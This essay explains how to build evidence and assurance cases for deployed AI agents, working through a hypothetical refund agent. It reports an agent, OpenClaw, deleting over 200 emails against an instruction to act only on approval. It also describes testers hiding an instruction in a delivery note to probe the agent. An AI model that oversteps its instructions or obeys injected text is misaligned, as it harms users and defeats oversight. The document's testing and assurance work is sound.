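# Evidence for safety claims about deployed AI agents, beyond checklists and self-assessment

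## Safety claims, evidence and checklists

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through tools such as email, databases or payments. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. Software around the model turns some of its output into actions, such as running a search, opening a file or sending a message. The software then passes the result back to the model, which generates the next step. This loop continues until the task ends or somebody stops it.

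An organisation that deploys an AI agent may have to show a customer, a regulator or its own board that the agent is safe. It often responds with a governance checklist (a list of practices or documents the organisation marks as in place), a self-assessment (a judgement by the party responsible for the system) or a certificate from an outside body. The value of these documents as evidence depends on what the organisation is calling safe and what kind of claim it makes about it.

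Safety is harder to show for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can act. A chatbot's failures mostly appear as harmful text, which a person still has to read and act on. According to *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), an agent's failures can include leaked private data, overwritten files and unauthorised decisions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that people also have fewer chances to step in before an agent causes damage.

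Some definitions include this lack of supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), for example, describes an agent as pursuing its goals "with little to no human oversight". The definition at the top does not specify a level of oversight, which is an advantage for questions about deployment because the organisation decides how closely people watch an agent.

### The model, the agent and the deployed system

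The word "safe" can describe a model, an agent or a deployed system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for armed forces, but it applies equally well to businesses. The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, its tools and the loop that runs them. The deployed system also includes the people and the organisation. For a business, the deployed system is the model together with its instructions, memory, tools, permissions, safeguards, operators and setting.

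To see why the difference matters, give one model two jobs. In the first job it drafts replies to customers' emails, and a clerk reads each draft before pressing send. In the second it sends the replies unaided. Suppose that one reply in every 1,000 contains details from another customer's file, and that the clerk catches nine of these mistakes out of ten. With the clerk in place, one email in 10,000 leaks somebody's data. Without the clerk it is one in 1,000. The model is identical in both jobs and makes exactly the same mistakes, so a test of the model alone would give the same score twice. The tenfold difference comes entirely from outside it. (The clerk's nine out of ten needs checking too. People who have approved a long run of good drafts may stop reading them closely.)

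In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar, deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. It behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but deleted the emails after Yue connected it to the real one. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. According to Ahmed's retelling in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), the real inbox was too large for the guardrail instructions that had worked in the pilot.

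The setting changed between the two inboxes, but nothing in these accounts suggests that the model did. The approval step seems to have existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, since the agent evidently had permission to delete all along. The clerk in the email example is a much stronger safeguard, because the model there cannot send email itself.

A bigger case, also at Meta, involved an AI-assisted tool that helped people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Attackers used it to get into other people's accounts. According to the breach record at the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people. It began on 17 April 2026 and was discovered 44 days later, on 31 May. In a letter to that office, quoted in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026), Meta's associate general counsel wrote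 that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". According to Meta, the fault was a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the email address given for a password reset matched the one on the account.

If Meta's explanation is right, someone could have tested the AI tool by itself, found nothing wrong, and still deployed a dangerous system. Users' account settings also mattered. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the attackers said their method failed wherever the user had turned on a second login step.

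Long before AI agents, safety engineers such as Nancy Leveson argued that safety is an emergent property of a whole system and never of a single component. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies this idea to AI. Blocking a model's access to a dangerous tool may well lower the risk, but it does not establish that the remaining risk is acceptable. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents that operate a computer as a person would, the way an organisation connects channels, tools, sessions and permissions can account for a large share of the risk. This claim rests on reasoning about how such agents fit together, not on measurement, but the two incidents at Meta are consistent with it.

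A developer's test results are useful to someone who buys a model and builds on it, but they cover only the model, which is one part of the finished system. The buyer chose the permissions, wrote the instructions and decided who, if anyone, approves which actions, so the buyer has to supply the evidence about those choices.

### A safety claim and an example

A safety claim is a statement that a named deployed system, used under stated operating conditions, keeps stated harms below a stated level. "Our agent is safe" specifies no conditions, harms or level, and is vague about the system. No test result could contradict it, so none can support it very well. The operating conditions are the tasks, users, data, permissions and environment for which the organisation makes the claim. If one of them changes, as when Yue switched inboxes, the claim no longer covers the case.

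An invented example makes this easier to follow. A retailer runs a refund agent that handles 50,000 customer conversations a month. The agent reads customers' messages and order records, and it can issue refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval. The retailer wants to make this claim:

> With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the refund agent's conversations lead to a harmful action, meaning an unauthorised payment or the disclosure of another customer's data. The claim holds for the agent as the retailer now runs it, with about 50,000 customer conversations a month, access to messages and order records, and the ability to issue refunds of up to $200 without approval.

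The 95% describes the strength of the evidence, not the share of conversations that go well. Roughly, it means that the retailer's method for estimating the harm rate would wrongly pass an agent at or over the limit no more than one time in twenty.

The limit is less strict than it sounds. With 50,000 conversations a month, an agent exactly at the limit of one in 10,000 would produce 5 harmful conversations a month on average, or 60 a year. If each were a wrongful refund at the $200 cap, the retailer would lose $1,000 a month, which it might accept. If each disclosed a customer's address and purchases, no cap would apply, and the harm would fall on customers who had never agreed to the risk. The claim counts both kinds of harm equally, so a careful retailer might decide to count them separately.

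The limit of five a month is also an average. If harmful conversations arrived independently of one another, an agent exactly at the limit would still produce eight or more in about one month out of eight. So neither a bad month nor a fairly good one would settle whether the claim is true. Harmful conversations probably aren't independent either, because attackers who find a trick that works will repeat it. The Instagram breach affected an average of about 460 people a day.

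### A practice exists, a practice works, a system is safe enough

Suppose the retailer's checklist includes an incident plan, and somebody has ticked the box. Three statements are now easy to run together.

1. "We have an incident plan." A practice exists.
2. "We stopped the agent within two minutes in a drill." A practice works, at least on the day somebody tried it.
3. "Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations leads to a harmful action." The system is safe enough in use.

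A completed checklist is evidence that a plan for shutting down an agent exists, provided that whoever ticked the box checked. It is almost no evidence that the plan would work. The same box could be ticked if the plan named a manager who has since left, or relied on a switch that stops new conversations but leaves current ones running.

There seems to be a wide gap between having a plan and testing it. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, which drew more than 3,400 responses, only 20% of respondents said their organisation had any process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk*. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 12% had a documented, regularly tested process and that 56% did not know how long a halt would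 take. The poll measures what respondents knew about their employers, and another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), so the true shares could be higher.

Computer security has made a similar distinction for years. Under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". When NIST announced a draft of its assessment guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it said that control assessments "are not about checklists". NIST's wording matches the three statements above closely but not exactly, because it concerns controls and the outcomes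 they produce, while a safety claim concerns how often the whole system does harm. Meta's letter shows how much "operating as intended" can differ from "producing the desired outcome".

There is the same gap between the retailer's drill and its claim. At 50,000 conversations a month, the refund agent handles a little more than one a minute, so a two-minute stop lets two or three more through, which is a good result. But the drill measures only the time after somebody gives the order to stop, and in a real failure somebody first has to notice the problem. If the retailer took 44 days to notice, as Meta did, the agent would handle about 73,000 conversations in the meantime. If an attacker were behind just one in a hundred of them and succeeded each time, the agent would take more than 700 harmful actions, while the limit for that period is about seven. The drill result would still be true,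 but it would have very little to do with how much harm the agent had done.

To get from the second statement to the third, the retailer needs evidence about the system as a whole, and an argument. Evidence is anything observed about the deployed system that bears on whether the claim is true, such as test results, logs, drill times and records of past failures. The argument explains why those observations, made under particular conditions, support a claim about ordinary use. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument between them create only "the appearance of assurance". They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the results may satisfy a process requirement without justifying conclusions about an agent in service. Because they worked from descriptions of the practices and did not run agents through them, they identified a weakness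 but did not measure how often conclusions drawn from the results are wrong.

Checklists are still useful. A reviewer can sometimes learn more from an unticked box than from a ticked one. If the retailer has no incident plan, for example, the reviewer knows to doubt any assurance about how quickly staff would respond. An agent can also be safe without meeting every item on the list. One that can only draft refunds for a person to approve might stay under the limit with a thin incident plan, while one that issues refunds without approval might exceed it with every practice in place.

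The retailer and its reviewers can use several kinds of evidence about the refund agent and several ways of examining that evidence, each to answer a different question.

- A checklist or self-assessment records which practices the retailer believes it has in place.
- An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, for why anyone should accept the claim.
- Threat modelling asks how the agent could cause harm, whether through attack, error, misuse or its own conduct.
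- With an impact assessment, the retailer works out who could be affected, how badly, and whether anyone could undo the harm.
- Tests show how often the agent does something harmful under conditions that the retailer controls, which leaves open whether the rate carries over to real customers.
- Monitoring is how the retailer learns whether the agent still behaves acceptably once those customers arrive.
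- Drills and usable logs are evidence of incident readiness: can staff stop a failure, and can they explain it afterwards?
- Certification answers whether an organisation, process or product meets a published standard, in the formal judgement of an outside body.
- In an independent review, outside experts look at all of this and judge whether it supports the claim.

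## What a completed checklist or self-assessment establishes

A retailer that wants to show that its refund agent is safe will probably start with a checklist or self-assessment. Governments have published several frameworks for this purpose, which take anywhere from an afternoon to months to complete. In nearly all of them, the organisation responsible for the system also supplies the answers.

### The main instruments in late 2026

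The best-known American example is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST released in January 2023 for voluntary use and is now revising. It has four functions, which the compliance firm IS Partners summarises as Govern (set policies and decide who is accountable), Map (understand the context and the people involved), Measure (evaluate performance and risks) and Manage (deal with the risks in order of priority). NIST lists 72 outcomes under these functions. One is that the organisation has a way to override or switch off a system that behaves in ways the organisation didn't intend, and has made someone responsible for doing so. Organisations typically write down what they do about each outcome, but NIST doesn't collect or mark the answers, and it doesn't certify anyone.

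Singapore's AI Verify adds some testing. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it in 2022. It covers 11 principles, such as safety, fairness and human oversight. A company answers questions about its processes, points to documents that support each answer, and for some principles runs software tests on its own model. The resulting report has no pass mark, and no outsider has to check it. The original tests suited models that sort or predict, such as credit-scoring models, and tools for language models came later.

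IMDA has also written a framework specifically for agents, which Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), it has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. The $200 cap on the refund agent is an example of limiting a risk in advance. Enabling end users to act responsibly helps the retailer less, because the end user may be trying to cheat the agent. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

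The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it too relies heavily on companies' own judgement. It places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Before selling or using one, the provider (roughly, whoever develops it or puts it into service under their own name) must carry out a conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in seven of the eight listed areas of high-risk use, including education, employment and law enforcement, do this through "internal control", with no outside assessor. Providers of biometric systems, the eighth area, need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied the official technical standards.

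*Annex VI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out three steps for internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the system after launch match that documentation. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Authorities can demand the documentation later, but nobody outside the company has to read it before launch. The Commission can require outside assessment in the seven areas after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough assessors.

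None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them:

- for the listed areas of use, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027
- for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028

The regulation attributes the new dates to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessment. The missing standards matter especially for internal control, because a provider without a standard has to decide for itself what the act's broad requirements mean and whether it has met them. Most systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly.

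The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the act, since handling refunds for a shop is not on the list. The retailer could still complete all four instruments voluntarily. It would then have policies, named staff, a file of documents and perhaps some test results for the model. Even if it completed them honestly, it could still have no estimate of whether one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong or one in 500.

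### What checklists do well

People forget steps they know, especially under pressure, and a checklist is a simple way to remind them. The team building the refund agent will think hard about refunds, but without a checklist item it may never consider who cancels the agent's database password when the project ends.

A checklist can also name who is responsible for each task, so that the security team and the customer service team don't each assume that the other is reading the agent's logs. And it leaves a dated record, so if something goes wrong in June, an investigator can compare what the retailer wrote in March with what it was doing.

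Whether any of this reduces harm is harder to establish. Surgeons seem to have studied the question far more closely than anyone in AI governance. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization list that the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the list was adopted and 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

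Urbach and colleagues (2014) then looked for the effect across a whole health system in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

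The checklist may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario, but the data don't fit a near-halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase.

The difference may come from how the hospitals introduced the list. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff, who knew that researchers were watching. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it almost always. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that many teams were not really using it. That is plausible, but Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms, so their data can't confirm it. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. The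 share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%, a big improvement, but 43% still missed at least one step with the checklist in place.

There are also more ordinary explanations. Four of the eight hospitals were in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily be chance. Ontario's hospitals are more like those four. Neither study had a control group, so anything else that changed at the same time would look like an effect of the checklist.

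An AI governance checklist is in a weaker position than either of these. The surgical checklist prompts people to act when it matters, while a governance checklist mostly records, weeks later, that somebody else did something. If Leape is right, Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect checklist use while missing much of the benefit. A reviewer with a fully ticked AI checklist has no better information than Ontario's government had.

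### When organisations judge themselves

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and notify applicants. Compliance still rests partly on self-assessment, because an outsider does the audit but the employer decides whether the law covers its tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The lack of an audit report from about 95% of the employers doesn't show that they were breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making", for example because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than anything else. Two employers could therefore use identical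 software and only one of them need an audit. An employer with nothing on its website might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have done the audit and decided not to publish it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Nearly all the audits that did appear reported an impact ratio above 0.8. (The ratio compares how often a tool selects different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76, and below 0.8 American regulators start to suspect discrimination.) Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but Wright and colleagues also consider it possible that employers with bad results found reasons why the law did not apply to them. Such employers had a financial incentive to do so, because a discrimination case that draws on a published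 audit could cost much more than the maximum fine for failing to comply, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

A wider search also found few audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well New York City enforced Local Law 144. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies, all of which had published audits. The department found one case of non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*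 that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. So there were apparent problems even among companies that had published audits, and the city department missed nearly all of them.

The 17 cases remain potential violations. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to investigate all 17 fully. It had relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors called the city's information line to complain, most of their calls never reached the department, and a city employee told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

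The city has a similar difficulty with its own AI. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (Route Fifty, 2026) describes a follow-up audit in which the Comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use. The city has made progress, including a new risk-assessment process, but it relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some of its risk assessments are voluntary. A tool that no agency reports will not get an assessment, and the completed assessments won't show that it is missing.

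American defence contractors provide a rare chance to compare a self-assessment with an outside assessment of the same organisation. They score their own computer security against 110 requirements, on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the US Department of Justice's March 2025 settlement announcement, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. The company did not correct the official record until June 2023, and later paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Prosecutors pursue bad cases, so this one does not show how often contractors overrate themselves, but it does show how far apart two scores can be when both assessors use the same requirements.

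### What agent developers disclose

The retailer will probably build its refund agent on another company's product, so some of the retailer's answers will depend on what that company has tested and will disclose. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities, risks and tests) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

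By contrast, 25 of the 30 had documented compliance with a general business standard, such as SOC 2 for data security or ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. A buyer is therefore much more likely to get a certificate than a test result. The 13 products for building business agents, the kind a retailer would most likely choose, had the least public information. Across eight topics related to safety, Staufer and colleagues found nothing public in 66% of the entries for these products, compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

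These counts cover only what companies disclosed, and a company that publishes nothing may have tested a great deal. The researchers wrote "None found" where they saw no public information and kept "None" for confirmed absence. They ran no tests themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded and only four made substantive comments. Failing to respond doesn't prove that a company ran no tests, though a company with good results had an easy opportunity to mention them. A retailer, unlike the researchers, can make the test results a condition of buying.

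### Why self-assessment fails, and what it is good for

The organisation usually chooses what to assess. New York's employers could decide that the law did not cover their software, and the retailer could similarly assess only "the AI model" and leave out the refund tool, the database permissions and the staff who handle complaints. Each answer might then be true, but the parts left out can still cause a lot of damage, as the Instagram breach shows.

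Even when a checklist has the right scope, a vague question can get the same answer for very different practices. For example, a manager can tick yes to "Is human oversight appropriate?" whether they approve every refund or only glance at a monthly summary.

The people answering also have an interest in the result. They may want to launch on time, or they may have told the board that the agent was ready. Few of them need to lie for this to matter. A team fixes the faults it has thought of, and then assesses the agent by looking for the faults it has thought of. (An outside auditor whom the company pays can have an interest in the result as well.)

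A completed checklist is weaker evidence when nobody checks the answers. A tick is evidence that a practice works only to the extent that organisations without the practice are less likely to tick the box. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all retailers have a reliable way to stop their agents, and that all of those retailers tick the box. If 60% of the others tick it too, a tick raises the probability that a retailer can stop its agent from 50% to about 63%. Now suppose that a reviewer visits some retailers and asks them to stop an agent, and that because of these visits only 10% of the others tick the box. A tick on the same form then raises the probability to about 91%.

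Self-assessment is still worth doing without waiting for outsiders, because insiders often know things that outsiders would take months to find. The retailer's engineers may know that the payment system sometimes times out, and that the agent then tries again and can pay a customer twice. An outside reviewer with only a week and a folder of policies would probably miss that. Wright and colleagues report that independent auditors of hiring tools in New York typically had no direct access to the tools' inner workings or training data, because these belonged to the vendor and the auditor's client was the employer.

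The retailer has this advantage only for the parts it runs itself, such as its order database. It may know no more about the model inside the agent than any other customer of the developer, so its checklist answers about how that model was trained or tested are neither independent nor based on inside knowledge. It would do better to state that these answers came from the developer and attach whatever the developer sent.

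### Turning a checklist item into a question

Suppose the retailer's checklist includes the line "The agent's access to customer data is restricted to what it needs," and someone has ticked yes. The tick doesn't establish how access is restricted. A rule in the database might return only the signed-in customer's orders, or a sentence in the agent's instructions might ask it to look only at those orders, which is roughly the kind of protection Summer Yue had for her inbox.

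A better version would be:

> When a tester signed in as one customer tries to get another customer's order details through the refund agent, how often does the database return those details to the agent?

To answer it, the retailer sets up test accounts with invented orders. Testers ask for another customer's order by its number, by name and by email address. They claim to be a husband collecting a parcel for his wife. They hide an instruction in a delivery note and see whether the agent follows it. Each time, they check the database log as well as the agent's reply, because an agent that receives the wrong record without revealing it may well reveal it next time.

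The entry on the form might then read: "0 of 400 attempts, agent version 3.2, 9 November 2026, tested by two people from another team, logs kept." Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the attempts. Unlike ticking a box, the test could have gone badly. Because the entry gives a version and a date, anyone can see that it is out of date once the retailer changes the agent or the database.

Four hundred attempts alone are far too few to establish a rate below 1 in 10,000. If the database enforces the restriction, the retailer can also show the rule itself, so the case no longer depends only on counting attempts. The answer covers one way of disclosing one kind of data. The retailer would need other questions to cover the messages the agent reads and unauthorised payments.

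## Stating the claim and building the assurance case

The 400 attempts on the order database gave the retailer an answer to one question about the refund agent. The retailer will need many more such answers, along with an explanation of why they justify believing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations goes wrong. Engineers call that explanation an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about safety. Writing one starts with the claim, because almost any evidence can look relevant to a vague claim.

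### From "our agent is safe" to a claim that could turn out false

"Our agent is safe" leaves out so much that it is easiest to repair one gap at a time.

The retailer edits its agent's instructions most weeks, so the safety claim has to name a numbered release. For release 3.2, the retailer records the model version, the instructions, the tools, the rules in the payment system and the staff who take over difficult conversations. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. If the model's developer offers fixed versions, the retailer should use one. If it doesn't, the retailer should say that the developer can change the system the claim covers at any time.

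The retailer next defines the agent's permissions. "Up to $200 without approval" could mean $200 per refund or $200 per order. Under the first reading, a customer could talk the agent into five $200 refunds on one order and get $1,000 without the agent exceeding its cap. The retailer chooses $200 per order and makes the payment system enforce that limit.

The operating conditions have to include people who are trying to cheat, because the refund agent will certainly meet them. Writing "normal use" would leave them out. The claim can reasonably be limited to conversations in English through the chat window on the retailer's website, since that is how the agent works. If the retailer later adds a telephone line, the claim won't cover it.

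The harms are harder to define than they seem. Suppose a customer falsely reports that a vase arrived broken, and the agent follows the refund policy and pays. A human clerk would have paid too, so it isn't obvious whether the payment was unauthorised. The retailer decides that a payment is unauthorised if it breaks the written refund policy given the information the agent had, goes to the wrong person, or goes out twice. Payments based on lies that would also have fooled a clerk don't count. This choice is defensible, but readers need to know about it, because such lies may well cost the retailer more than all the agent's mistakes together. The claim also doesn't cover refunds that the agent wrongly refuses.

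A tolerable level needs a denominator. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 monthly conversations concern refunds and most of the rest are about where a parcel is. Five wrongful payments a month is one in 10,000 of all conversations but one in 2,000 of those about refunds. The retailer can keep using the rate for all conversations if it also publishes the rate for refund conversations. Otherwise it could lower its reported rate by encouraging more questions about parcels, without preventing any wrongful payments.

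Then there is confidence. Without a stated level, ten clean conversations would support the claim as well as 100,000. Finally, the claim needs an end, which means a date and a short list of changes that void it sooner. The result is longer than "our agent is safe", but most of the extra words give somebody a way to show that it is false:

> With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations with refund agent 3.2 lead to an unauthorised payment or the disclosure of another customer's data. The claim covers English-language web chat with customers, including those who try to cheat, at about 50,000 conversations a month. The agent can read messages and order records, and can refund up to $200 per order without approval. The claim lapses on 31 May 2027, or earlier if the retailer changes the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions.

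### How much risk is tolerable, and who accepts it

None of this explains why the limit is 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 1,000. British safety regulators have thought about such questions for decades. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. It treats risks in the top band as unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. It usually requires no further reduction of risks in the bottom band. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if whoever creates it has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. For members of the public, the middle band runs from a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year down to 1 in a million.

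The match with the retailer's 1 in 10,000 is a coincidence, since the regulator was counting deaths per person, not bad conversations. The bands are more useful here than the numbers because they imply that a retailer under its limit may still need to reduce the risk further. If two days of engineering would prevent half of the remaining disclosures, the retailer should do it.

Another way to choose a level is to look at what the agent replaces. Suppose an audit of old conversations shows that human clerks made a harmful mistake once in 4,000, or about 12 times a month at the present volume. To meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, the agent would have to be two and a half times as good. Lee and colleagues note that such comparisons have a weakness, because nobody ever certified the old system as safe. The patterns of error can also differ. Clerks make scattered mistakes, and a clerk who has fallen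 for a trick may warn the others, whereas an agent may fall for the same trick every time somebody tries it. The agent could therefore have a much worse week than the clerks ever did, even if its average error rate is the same.

However the retailer chooses its limit, it should do so before it sees the test results. Otherwise, a team that has just measured a rate of 1 in 6,000 can find reasons to set the limit at 1 in 5,000, which the result already meets.

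Some risk will remain, and a named person has to accept it. NIST's Risk Management Framework assigns this to an "authorizing official", a senior executive who answers for the consequences and can refuse to let the system run. The manager of the refund agent project is a poor candidate because they want to launch. The finance director can reasonably accept $1,000 a month in wrongful refunds, since the money belongs to the company.

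Disclosures are harder because nobody at the retailer can accept, on a customer's behalf, the risk that a stranger learns where she lives. The board can still decide to run the agent, within the law, but doing so imposes a risk on other people and calls for a stricter limit. Under European Union data protection law, a company that finds a high risk to people's data and cannot reduce it must also consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

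### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars, healthcare systems and high-rise buildings have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

Many of them follow a scheme called claims-arguments-evidence. As Lee and colleagues define the terms, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that gets the reader from one to the other. For the retailer's database the three might be:

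- Claim: the database gives the agent only the signed-in customer's orders.
- Evidence: 0 of 400 attempts to get somebody else's order succeeded.
- Argument: the attempts covered every way in which the agent can ask for an order, so a hole in the rule would probably have let at least one through.

People are most likely to leave out the argument, since it can feel too obvious to write down. The argument is also the weakest part of this example, because "every way in which the agent can ask" might not be true. Feakins and colleagues found the same omission in a published template for AI systems that might help with cyberattacks. The template supports its claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. A reader can see that somebody ran tests but not why those tests would have revealed a *novel* attack.

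An assumption is something the argument takes as true without supporting it. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. "The testers never tried looking up an order by its tracking number" is a good defeater. "AI is unpredictable" is too general to be one, because nobody could say what would answer it.

Some engineers draw the same reasoning as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims become "goals", arguments become "strategies" and evidence becomes "solutions", while context and assumptions have their own symbols. In a large case, a diagram makes unsupported goals easier to find. The refund agent's case is small enough for an indented list.

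### One branch of the refund agent's case

The top of the list might look like this:

- Claim 1: fewer than 10 in 100,000 conversations lead to a harmful action.
  - Claim 1.1: fewer than 8 in 100,000 lead to an unauthorised payment.
  - Claim 1.2: fewer than 2 in 100,000 disclose another customer's data.
    - Claim 1.2.1: the order database gives the agent only the signed-in customer's records.
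    - Claim 1.2.2: the agent carries nothing over from one customer's conversation to another's.

The argument under claim 1 is arithmetic. The retailer has defined only two kinds of harmful action, so the overall rate cannot exceed the sum of their rates. The retailer chose to give disclosures the smaller share of the allowance of 10 because they call for a stricter limit.

Dividing the claim doesn't weaken the 95%, as long as the agent has to pass on both counts. An agent at or over the overall limit must be at or over at least one of the smaller limits. If the method for checking that limit wrongly passes such an agent no more than one time in twenty, the two checks together can't wrongly pass it more often than that. (The smaller limits do take more testing.)

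The argument for claim 1.2 starts from the premise that the agent can disclose only information that has reached it. Its designers know of two ways it could get another customer's data, by looking it up in the database or by remembering it from an earlier conversation. If both are blocked, the agent has no such data to disclose.

The retailer has two pieces of evidence for claim 1.2.1. The first is the database rule, a few lines of code that attach the signed-in customer's number to every request, together with a review by an engineer from another team. The database applies the rule before the agent receives anything, so a customer cannot get around it by persuading the agent. The second is the result of 0 in 400 attempts, which were made to check that the rule is switched on and works in the live system.

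The evidence for claim 1.2.2 is a setting that starts every conversation with an empty memory, and a test of that setting. Testers tell the agent an invented code word in one conversation and try to get the agent to repeat it in 300 others, but the word never appears.

Now someone looks for defeaters. An engineer from the delivery team remembers that the agent can also track parcels by querying the courier's system, which has no record of who is signed in and returns a name and address for any valid tracking number. So there is a third route, and the argument under claim 1.2 was wrong even though every piece of evidence beneath it was sound. The retailer changes the tool to check first that the tracking number belongs to one of the signed-in customer's orders. Testers make 200 attempts with other people's tracking numbers and get nothing. The engineer then goes through the agent's full list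 of tools, finds no fourth route, and records the defeater and how it was answered.

The security team raises the second defeater, which is that the person signed in may not be the customer. A thief with a stolen password could ask where the last parcel went, and the agent would read out the victim's address even though the database rule worked perfectly. The retailer doesn't know how often this happens. If thieves were behind one conversation in 5,000 and got an address in a fifth of those, that alone would be 4 disclosures in 100,000 conversations, twice the limit for claim 1.2.

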